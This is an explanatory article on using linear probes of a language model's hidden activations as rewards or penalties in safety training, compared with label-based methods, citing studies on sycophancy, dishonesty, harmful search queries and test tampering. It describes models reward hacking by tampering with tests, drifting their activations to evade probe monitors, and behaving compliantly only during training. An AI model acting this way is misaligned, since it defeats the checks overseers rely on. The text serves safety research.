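# Activation-based training signals for language model safety, compared with training on labelled examples

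## What are activation-based and data-based training signals?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one according to those probabilities, repeating until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. It then writes fluently, but it does not reliably refuse a request for bomb instructions or correct a user who is wrong. Safety training changes the parameters further to make harmful or dishonest answers less likely.

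Safety training needs a signal, a number that separates better answers from worse ones. In data-based training, this signal depends only on text. People or another program label answers as good or bad, and training makes the good ones more probable. An activation-based signal comes from inside the model. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden activations, and a small classifier called a probe can detect a property such as dishonesty from them. The probe's score then serves as a reward, a penalty or a label. Researchers have tried this mostly in 2025 and 2026, on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The largest models in use are far bigger, and whether the results carry over to them is an open question.

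### Hidden activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the token's original vector plus the output of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and layers pass information through it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It has 3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one of twenty open models examined in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). The model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer,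 so the output text preserves rather little of what the model computed along the way.

A vector of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The individual coordinates need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. The classic illustration comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman": the difference is an arrow that stands for gender. The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to whole networks and holds that they represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A linear probe relies on exactly this. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the products and adds an offset:

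score = w · h + b

The weights w pick out the direction, and a high score means that the activation lies far along it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, because some models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version has a fair amount of support for properties that matter to safety. Researchers have found linear representations of truthfulness, honesty, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. But each finding is specific to one model, one layer, one dataset and one definition of the feature. The survey gives an example of how much the definition can matter. In a network trained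 on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. "Harmful" and "dishonest" are also human categories, and a model may use different ones.

Being able to read a property from a model's activations also doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe's weights and a shift added to the activations are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The two transform by different rules when the activations are rewritten in new coordinates. Evidence that a probe reads dishonesty well therefore does not show that the model's behaviour depends on the direction the probe reads.

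### Training on text

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of data-based training. People write or collect good answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in them. Writing good answers takes a lot of work, and people often find it easier to compare two answers. The other methods use such comparisons.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The model being trained is called the policy (π), and the score is called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure, including the usual assumption that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability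 σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An LLM judge, a language model that grades the policy's answers against written instructions, can replace the human labellers or the reward model.

A reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and a policy that chases the reward without restraint soon leaves them behind. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another). For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy is trained to maximise the average of

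r(x, y) − β · (log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x))

where π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model costs 0.23 of reward. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

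Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty has a known form: the reference probability of each answer times exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. One can solve that equation for the reward, which gives β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison of two answers to the same prompt uses only the difference between their rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

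loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. The formula includes the reference model, so the loss itself restrains the policy from drifting away from that model.

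All of these methods change the hidden activations, because they change the parameters that produce them. However, they evaluate only the words of an answer, not the activations.

### One request under each signal

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The user insists that this is true and wants no ambiguity or sceptics in the article. The open model Qwen3-14B wrote it as requested, including whistleblowers and suppressed records.

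For supervised fine-tuning, someone would have to supply a better answer, perhaps one that offers help with persuasive writing but corrects the premise. For DPO, the same person would pair that answer with the hoax article and mark which is preferable. A reward model would score the article by its similarity to answers that labellers liked or disliked. An LLM judge would identify the claim as false and give the article a lower score. The text is enough to judge the answer in this case, because anyone can check whether the dinosaur existed.

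When the judge cannot check a claim, a well-written defence of a falsehood looks much like a well-written defence of a truth. Even a judge who knows the facts cannot tell from the article whether the model was mistaken or was going along with the user. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test around this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They count a statement as a lie when it contradicts the model's belief, which they take to be the answer the model consistently gives when asked neutrally. A judge can therefore tell a lie from a mistake using text alone, but only by asking additional questions that the model answers candidly.

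A dishonesty probe measures something different from what the judge assesses, because it works on the model's activations at the tokens of the article. If the model's internal state differs between sincere and insincere assertion, and the probe has learned to detect that difference, an insincere article gets a high score however polished the prose. If the model was instead mistaken about the palaeontology, a good dishonesty probe should give the article a low score even if it is entirely false.

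The motive for activation-based training is that an objective defined on outputs rewards answers that look aligned, and a more capable model may learn to produce such answers without adopting the intended behaviour, for example by complying only during training. Greater knowledge alone does not seem to make models more honest. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also expect activation-based signals to be most useful for training honesty. Their own experiment concerned toxic language, which a text classifier detects well, and they expected no advantage there. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, reports that earlier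 comparisons between probes and text-only monitors gave mixed results.

Training against a probe can run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which becomes a target can stop being a good measure. In the hoax article example, the model can lower the probe's score by no longer writing such articles, or by writing them with activations that the probe doesn't detect, and the reward is the same either way. Text-based rewards have a version of this problem, since a policy can learn to produce whatever a judge scores highly. But developers also want to use probes to audit finished models, and a probe is of little use for that if the model has learned to evade it. For this reason, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique".

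### Two uses of labels

Most probes are themselves trained on labelled data, so the contrast between "activations" and "data" is a little misleading. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset for its harmfulness probes. Wehner and Fritz fitted each of their toxicity probes to 500 of the model's responses, labelled by a text classifier, so the probes could have learned the classifier's mistakes. *Telling FIBS* mentions methods that find a truth direction without labels, but they are not the usual choice.

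The comparison is between two ways of using labels. They can train the model directly, by raising the probability of good answers and lowering that of bad ones, or they can train a probe that then scores whatever the model writes next. Wehner and Fritz's experiment with DPO isolates this difference quite well. For each prompt, they generated five candidate responses and took the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. The text classifier ranked the candidates in one version and the probe ranked them in the other, and the training that followed was the same.

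A reward model can also score new answers without new labels, so that ability is not unique to probes. As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, a reward model is often a copy of the language model with a linear layer on top of its last layer, which makes it a linear readout of activations too. But those activations belong to a separate network that reads the finished text, so changes to the policy's internal state alone cannot affect them. A probe reads the policy's own activations, which training alters, and this is the source of both the method's promise and its danger.

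Labels also determine what a probe's score means. Wu and Wei's sycophancy data consist of short conversations in which a user states a claim and the assistant agrees, and each label records whether the claim is false. A probe could do very well on these data by detecting only whether the claim is true, without detecting eagerness to please.

### Measuring a detector

Take nine answers, four of which defend a false claim, and suppose a probe gives them these scores:

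| Answers | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| Four dishonest | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Five honest | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

Using the probe as an alarm requires a threshold. At 0.5, the probe flags three of the four dishonest answers (a true positive rate of 75%) and one of the five honest ones (a false positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four dishonest answers but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

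AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. In the table, the dishonest answer scores higher than the honest one in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Wu and Wei report how well probes tell true statements from false ones in Qwen2.5 models. With a million labels and a probe that reads every layer, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on the smallest model (half a billion parameters) to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). Most models that researchers have trained against probes are at the small end of this size range, where probes are less accurate. Probes may provide a better training signal on larger models, though those models may also be better at evading them.

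A probe with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Among 10,000 answers of which 40 are dishonest, the probe above, with its threshold at 0.5, would catch 30 and wrongly flag 1,992. If each flag reduced the model's reward, nearly all the penalties would fall on honest answers. The AUROC also describes the probe's performance only on the cases used to measure it. During training, the model writes new answers and its activations change, so an AUROC of 0.85 measured before training may not hold for those answers.

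## How does a direction in the activations become a reward?

To use a direction in training, researchers fit a probe to labelled answers, choose where in the model and in the answer to apply it, and decide how its score should affect the policy. Almost all the examples below come from models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

### Fitting the direction

Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probe follows a common recipe. They gave Gemma-3-1B, a model with a billion parameters, toxic comments to respond to, let it write up to 64 tokens for each, and recorded the hidden activations at every layer. They averaged the vectors over the tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt, so each response became one vector per layer. After rescaling every coordinate to mean zero and variance one, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns the linear score from the previous section into a probability:

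p = σ(w · h + b)

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make the labels most probable, with a small penalty on large weights. The penalty is there because a probe with more than a thousand coordinates and only 500 examples could match the labels by fitting noise. Wehner and Fritz fitted a separate probe to each layer and kept the one at layer 20, which had the highest AUROC on held-out responses.

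An even simpler method subtracts the average activation of the good cases from the average of the bad ones. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used it to find a direction for taking shortcuts. They wrote pairs of similar sentences in which one speaker plans to game a measure and the other plans to do the job. In one pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second fixes the problem. They computed the direction from 60 pairs, and it ordered all 20 held-out pairs correctly. That test is rather easy, since the same people wrote all the pairs in the same style. They also tried the direction on programming, a harder test because none of the sentences were about programming. It separated answers that tampered with the tests from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, while control directions for verbosity, formality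 and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can produce quite different directions from the same data. Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Bad answers average 2 higher than good ones on the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 4 within each group, and 1 higher on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means is (2, 1), which points mostly along the first coordinate. If each group is normally distributed and the coordinates are independent, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, giving (0.125, 4), which points almost entirely along the second. Logistic regression approaches this direction given enough examples. The difference of means needs fewer examples but includes whatever else differs between the two groups.

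### Choosing the tokens

In these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a probe's score can reflect only the text up to the position it reads. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) used the activation at the last token of an answer because only that one can draw on the whole text. They fitted a linear classifier on every layer and combined the results with learned weights, so they didn't have to pick one layer.

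In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search engine, and the models became more willing to send it harmful queries. They take their score from the activations at a single token in the middle of the text, the marker that opens a query, and their direction is a difference of means at that marker. The score reflects the question and the reasoning up to the search, but not the query itself, which comes after the marker. It can still be informative, because the model's state at the marker helps determine what it searches for.

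Wu and Tang say their training score comes from the last token of the prompt. They almost certainly don't mean this literally, because all answers to the same prompt would then get the same score, and their method needs those scores to differ.

Averaging the score over tokens uses the whole answer but dilutes a signal confined to a few tokens. Suppose a 200-token answer contains an invented date that takes up five tokens, each scoring 4, and the other tokens score 0. The average is 0.1. The model can halve that to 0.05 by padding the answer to 400 tokens, without removing the invented date.

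An attention-based probe learns which tokens to weight. It computes a weight for each token from that token's activation, using a second learned vector q, and then takes a weighted average:

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ), score = Σₜ aₜ · v(hₜ)

Here v(hₜ) is the contribution of token t, computed by a linear function or a small network. If exp(q · h) is 100 at the five tokens of the date and 1 elsewhere, the date tokens receive 72% of the weight in the short answer and 56% in the long one. The short answer scores 2.9 and the long one 2.2, so padding helps much less.

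In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) switched to such a probe after early experiments on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Their first logistic probes, which read averaged or last-token activations, were very sensitive to answer length, and the model easily evaded them as its answers grew longer during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims. One of their probes marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and another reads only the tokens of that claim.

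### Thresholds and calibration

The probe also needs a threshold if training treats flagged answers differently from the rest. Wehner and Fritz chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on 50 held-out responses. Wong and colleagues set thresholds to aim for a particular false positive rate, which was 5% in most runs.

A threshold chosen on one kind of text may perform very differently on another. In the coding experiment, Wong and colleagues trained their probe on examples of deception and sycophancy unrelated to programming. On programming answers, the threshold meant to give 5% false positives gave 9.6% and caught 51% of the tampering. A threshold meant to give 10% false positives gave 39.7%.

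Many methods use a probe's score as the size of a penalty, so the probe needs to be calibrated. A probe is calibrated if, of all the answers it scores near 0.8, about 80% are bad. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but turns a penalty of 0.2 into 0.04. Prasad and colleagues checked both the calibration and the AUROC of their probes before using them as rewards.

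A probe's scores can be badly calibrated. On medical questions, Wong and colleagues' sycophancy probe gave scores above 0.93 to 48% of the answers that were not sycophantic. A penalty proportional to this score would reduce the reward for many good answers nearly as much as for bad ones. Calibration also fails when bad answers become rarer. If a probe is calibrated on data in which half the answers are bad, an answer it scores at 0.9 has only about an 8% chance of being bad when only 1% of answers are bad.

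### Prediction and causation

A probe can detect a property accurately even if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the information the probe uses. If toxic responses are shorter than polite ones, a probe meant to detect toxicity might detect brevity instead. A layer may also record a fact about the text that no later layer uses. Prasad and colleagues point out that to show the model uses the information, one has to change the activations and observe a change in behaviour.

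Steering is the usual way of doing that. It adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + α · d

Yang and colleagues tried several directions on prompts designed to make a model search before it could refuse. The best direction for their Qwen model raised the average safety of its search queries from 36.1 to 64.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the model added phrases such as "legal consequences" to them. A direction for refusal, found by the same kind of averaging, changed the wording of refusals but not the queries. A penalty based on the refusal direction would therefore have targeted that wording instead of unsafe searches.

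As a control, they also trained with a random direction in place of the chosen one, and safety did not recover. This is weaker evidence than the steering, because the random direction didn't give a positive score on any of the roughly 30,000 training queries, so the model never received a penalty. The control rules out the rest of the training setup as the cause of the recovery, but it can't show that a penalty of the same size along some other direction would have failed.

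When a probe's score is used only to rank finished answers, it just needs to correlate with the property. One of the methods below changes the activations directly during training, which also requires the direction to have a causal effect on the property.

### A penalty in the reward

The most direct method subtracts the score from the reward for the task:

r = r_task − λ · p

The coefficient λ sets the price of a high score. How this changes the model depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, and most of the experiments in this section use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is called the advantage:

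Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training changes the probability of an answer's tokens in proportion to the size of the answer's advantage, raising it if the advantage is positive and lowering it if the advantage is negative.

For example, if three answers in a group of four pass the tests for a programming problem, the task rewards might be 1, 1, 0 and 1. The probe scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the first answer probably passed by tampering. Without the probe, the mean reward is 0.75, and the advantages before division by the standard deviation are 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and 0.25, so training would encourage the tampering as much as the two honest solutions. With λ = 1, subtracting the probe scores changes the rewards to 0.1, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.425. The advantages are now −0.325, 0.475, −0.525 and 0.375, so training discourages the first answer. The honest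 solutions' advantages rise because the large penalty on the first answer lowers the group's mean by more than their own small penalties lower their rewards.

| λ | Success, probe 0.9 | Success, probe 0.1 | Failure, probe 0.1 | Success, probe 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.295 | −0.705 | 0.275 |
| 1 | −0.325 | 0.475 | −0.525 | 0.375 |
| 5 | −2.625 | 1.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

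At λ = 0.2, the tampering still has a positive advantage. It turns negative once λ passes 0.43. Above 3.3, the failed answer also gets a positive advantage, only because its probe score is low. At λ = 5, the model would learn to write wrong answers with low probe scores as well as right ones. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the size of the update but doesn't restore the balance between the task reward and the probe score.

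The right λ depends on the scales of the penalty score and the reward. Yang and colleagues' score is the cosine between the activation and the harmful direction, with negative values set to zero. It averaged about 0.04 among the ordinary training queries that fell on the harmful side. With their λ of 16, the typical penalty for these queries was about 0.64, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They tried 8, 16 and 32, and chose 16 because it improved safety the most without reducing accuracy.

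When the penalty depends on a threshold, one can estimate how large it must be. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, an answer earns 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so successful tampering earns 3.5. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time when tampering takes off, which gives it an average of 1.55. A penalty of λ on every flagged answer costs the tampering λ times the true positive rate and the honest attempt λ times the false positive rate. Tampering stops paying when

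λ · (true positive rate − false positive rate) > 3.5 − 1.55

With the rates of 51% and 9.6% from above, λ has to exceed 4.7 for the penalty to outweigh the reward gained by tampering. The standard penalty in these experiments was 3, so on this estimate tampering increased the model's total reward from the start, before the model had learned any way to evade the probe. A penalty of 6 is above the threshold and one of 1.5 is far below it. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that their low-weight penalties failed to reduce tampering. But at double the standard weight, with a penalty proportional to the score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model returned only wrong answers, as in the last row of the table.

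When every answer in a group fails, the size of λ has no effect. The task rewards are equal, so the only differences come from the probe, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. If the probe scores are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive λ. Differences that are probably noise then produce a full-sized update. This can happen often on hard problems, which may be one reason why proportional penalties led to degenerate runs. A penalty with a threshold gives no signal in such a group unless the probe flags some of the answers.

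### Other ways to use the score

The score can also be a positive reward. Prasad and colleagues ask the model to keep, retract or correct a claim that a probe has flagged, and other probes then estimate the probability that the retraction or correction resolved the problem. The reward is this probability multiplied by two ratings from a language model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so a correction rated zero for legibility gets no reward, however high its probe score. When the score is added to the reward instead, rewarding 1 − p rather than penalising p makes no difference under GRPO, because it adds the same constant to every answer's reward and GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

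Wu and Tang build the probe into the calculation of the advantage. They first express each answer's score relative to its group:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of s) / max(standard deviation of s, 0.1)

The floor of 0.1 keeps z small when the scores are nearly equal. They then reduce the rewards of answers with a positive z, in one of two ways:

additive: r′ = r − α · max(z, 0)

multiplicative: r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z)) if z > 0, otherwise r′ = r

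Only above-average scores change the reward, because a bonus for low scores would reward the model for continually lowering its score. Answers with below-average scores still gain when the group's mean reward falls, for the same reason as in the example above, but an answer far below the average score gains no more than one just below it. Wu and Tang make this change before GRPO normalises the rewards, so the mean and standard deviation include it.

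They call the multiplicative form a discount, but it can also make a reward negative. For any positive z, σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1, so a flagged answer keeps up to half its reward at α = 1. At α = 2, the value they chose, the factor is negative, and so is the reward for a flagged success. Suppose half of a group tampers and gets equally high scores, so that z = 1 for these answers. A reward of 3.5 becomes 0.94 at α = 1, still above the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails, and −1.62 at α = 2. This fits their results on the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, where the tampering rate after training was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

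However, because the score is relative to the group, z is zero for every answer if all the answers involve tampering and score equally high, so there is no penalty.

Developers can also discard flagged answers, which Wong and colleagues call screening. They leave a flagged answer out of the group's mean and standard deviation and set its advantage to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it except through the KL penalty, which Wong and colleagues keep. An answer that tampers without being flagged still gets its full reward. Heavy screening also leaves fewer answers to learn from.

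For the group of four, the methods give these advantages, again before division by the standard deviation:

| Method | Success, probe 0.9 | Success, probe 0.1 | Failure, probe 0.1 | Success, probe 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional penalty, λ = 1 | −0.325 | 0.475 | −0.525 | 0.375 |
| Penalty of 1 for scores above 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wu and Tang, multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.02 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
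| Discard scores above 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

The score can also label pairs for DPO, as in Wehner and Fritz's experiment from the previous section. Deng and colleagues make the label a matter of degree. They convert the two scores R⁺ and R⁻ of a preferred and a rejected answer into a confidence

γ = exp(αR⁺) / (exp(αR⁺) + exp(αR⁻))

and mix two DPO losses, one for each order of the pair. The purpose requires a weight of γ on the given order and 1 − γ on the reverse, although their printed formula has the weights the other way round, apparently by a slip. At γ = 0.5, the two losses balance and the pair gives the model no reason to prefer either answer. They update the probe along with the model, because its activations shift.

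The last method puts the probe into the loss itself. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments with the loss

L = L_LM + λ · p(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The probe's weights stay fixed, and training computes how each parameter of the model affects p through the activations h. Nothing else in this section differentiates the score, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

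### What the gradient changes

Reinforcement learning tries to increase the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of their probability times their reward:

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy π. Take the reward as a fixed number for each answer. Only π then depends on θ, and since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

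∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The policy gradient is an average over answers that the policy writes, so it can be estimated by sampling. Each sampled answer contributes the gradient of its log-probability, weighted by its reward or, in GRPO, by its advantage. The probe score p is part of this weight, but the formula contains no derivative of p. The update therefore makes some answers more probable and others less, without computing how the activations should change to lower the score.

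If the probe reads the policy's own activations, p depends on θ, and the exact gradient has a second term, −λ times the average of ∇p. Policy gradient methods leave this term out and treat each answer's score as a fixed number that doesn't depend on θ.

The differentiated loss consists of precisely the kind of term that they omit. For the logistic probe, the chain rule gives

∇(λp) = λ · p(1 − p) · w · ∂h/∂θ

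Reducing this loss pushes the activation h in the direction −w. The push is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, so it is strongest on borderline cases. In Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed dataset, so training can lower the penalty on a given comment only by changing how the model represents the same words.

Moving activations away from the direction w should make the model less toxic if later layers use w to produce toxic language. Otherwise, training can shift the activations without changing the behaviour. A reward penalty is less prone to this problem because the score affects training only by influencing which texts become more probable.

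Like all training, reinforcement learning shifts the activations, though the derivation might suggest otherwise. Yang and colleagues found that after 200 steps of training for search, with no probe in the reward, the activations at search queries lay about 2.5 times as far along the harmful direction as in the original models.

Penalizing the probe's score can also make the model's activations drift in the direction that lowers it. Wong and colleagues measured this by running the original and trained models over the same text and comparing the probe's scores. In their basic probe runs, the trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37), even though no gradient passed through the probe. They note that this contradicts earlier work. One plausible reason for the drift is that reinforcing a low-scoring answer also reinforces the internal computation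 that produced it, which then carries over to other answers.

Wu and Tang fitted their directions again after reinforcement learning and found that the new ones had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals. This looks like the opposite result, but the activations of particular answers can still move along a direction that stays the same. They also made this comparison on models trained without any penalty on the direction, so it doesn't show what such a penalty would do.

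### Whose activations?

A developer can take the score from the current policy or from a frozen copy that training never changes. The two are identical at the first step, but the policy then changes as it learns.

With a frozen copy, the policy writes the answer and the score is computed from the copy's activations as it processes that answer. The score then depends only on the text, so changes in the policy's own activations don't affect it unless they change the text, and the second term of the gradient is exactly zero. Training can still lead the policy to wording that gets a low score from the copy, just as it can lead to wording that gets a favorable rating from an LLM judge.

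A frozen copy with a probe therefore works like a small reward model, and it loses part of the appeal of using activations. If the policy writes that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the score reflects how the copy represents the article while reading it, not whether the policy was sincere while writing it. This may be good enough for a property that shows in the text. For honesty, the score can fail to match the policy's sincerity, especially if the policy has learned facts since the copy was made.

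Yang and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues both compute rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the model. This requires a second set of parameters in memory but can add little computation, since the copy reads text without generating any. Yang and colleagues put the extra computation at 0.3% per training step. Prasad and colleagues also tested whether, after training, it mattered if the probe read the frozen copy or the trained policy. They used the probe to pick the best of 32 corrections, and the success rates were nearly the same with either model. This result came from a single training run, and the policy had never gained anything by changing how its own activations scored. The test is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a policy can gain reward by doing so.

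Wong and colleagues compute the score from the current policy's activations as it generates the answer, which they consider the most realistic arrangement for large-scale training. This needs no second model. But a change in the policy's activations can lower the penalty without any change in the text, which is how the drift they measured increased the reward.

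## What have activation rewards achieved in reinforcement learning?

In the earliest work covered in this section, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) fitted a probe to a reward model's activations and subtracted its score from the reward. They used the result to choose among answers written by a separate language model, without any reinforcement learning. Three groups have since used activation scores in reinforcement learning, with models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, to make search queries safer, reduce false claims and stop models from tampering with tests. All three report improvements, but two of their best-known figures are misleading about what the activation signal contributed.

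### A sycophancy penalty on a reward model

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement. Papadatos and Freedman looked for this tendency in UltraRM, a reward model built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had 398 labelled answers from four sources: opinion questions, questions about film reviews, open questions and comments on poems. In the opinion questions, the sycophantic answer agrees with the user, and a probe trained only on these penalised all agreement. They therefore added the film review questions, where an answer counted as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong about the reviewer's verdict. The probe at layer 16 classified 94% of held-out answers correctly.

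They had a model write 32 comments on each of a set of poems, then chose the weight λ so that the spread of the penalty across these comments was three quarters of the spread of the reward. If the penalty and the reward are uncorrelated, the probe accounts for 36% of the variance in the combined score and the original reward accounts for the other 64%.

The test also has models comment on poems. A model comments on each poem three times: once without the user's opinion, once after the user says they like it, and once after the user says they dislike it. GPT-4 judges which comments are more positive. Starling-LM, which was trained against a different reward model, commented more positively than in its neutral comment on 70% of the poems the user said they liked and 7% of those the user said they disliked. Sycophancy is measured as the difference between these percentages, here 63 points, and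 would be near zero if the user's opinion did not affect the comments.

Papadatos and Freedman optimised against the reward using best-of-N sampling, in which the 7-billion-parameter OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments and they kept the highest-scoring one. On 300 poems, the gap widened as the number of comments grew when they selected by UltraRM's own reward, but narrowed when they used the penalised reward. With the reward model used to train Starling-LM, the ordinary reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

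The test has a weakness, because the probe's training data included pairs of comments on poems in which the sycophantic comment followed the user's opinion and the other was neutral. The probe may have learned to favour lukewarm comments, which would narrow the gap on new poems without making the criticism more accurate. The test also used best-of-N sampling, which does not change the language model's parameters, so the model could not learn to evade the probe.

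In a Stanford student report, *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro added a term to the reward based on the projection of the model's activations onto a sycophancy direction. The projection fell by more than one standard deviation below its original level, but an LLM judge's ratings of sycophancy did not change significantly. The effects were small and came from one model and one task, but they show that a lower projection is not enough to establish that behaviour has improved.

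### Safer search queries

In work first released in October 2025, Yang and colleagues tried to repair damage caused by training itself. They trained instruction-tuned models, which already refused most harmful requests, to answer questions with a search engine. The reward was mainly for correct answers, with a small addition for retrieving a passage that contained the answer, so it favoured search queries that stayed close to the question.

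The trained models still refused harmful requests about as often as before training. When asked how to launder money, for example, the Qwen model declined and then searched for the legal consequences. The trained models refused less often when the user told them to begin with a search, or when the researchers wrote the first words of the response. In one such case, the original model made one harmless search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful searches in a row.

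An LLM judge rated the safety of every query, on a scale that Yang and colleagues converted to 0–100. Its ratings correlated well with those of human raters (0.86), although the humans were somewhat stricter. The paper describes search safety as falling by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the instruction-tuned models. Those percentages actually match a different comparison, between the trained model without the trigger and the same model with it. The trained Qwen model scored 72.3 without a trigger and 22.7 with one, which is a fall of 68.6%. Most of that is due to the trigger, because the original model also does badly under it:

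| Search safety under the trigger | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before search training | 37.0 | 22.5 |
| After search training, no penalty | about 30 | about 18 |
| After search training, with the penalty | 39.7 | 24.8 |

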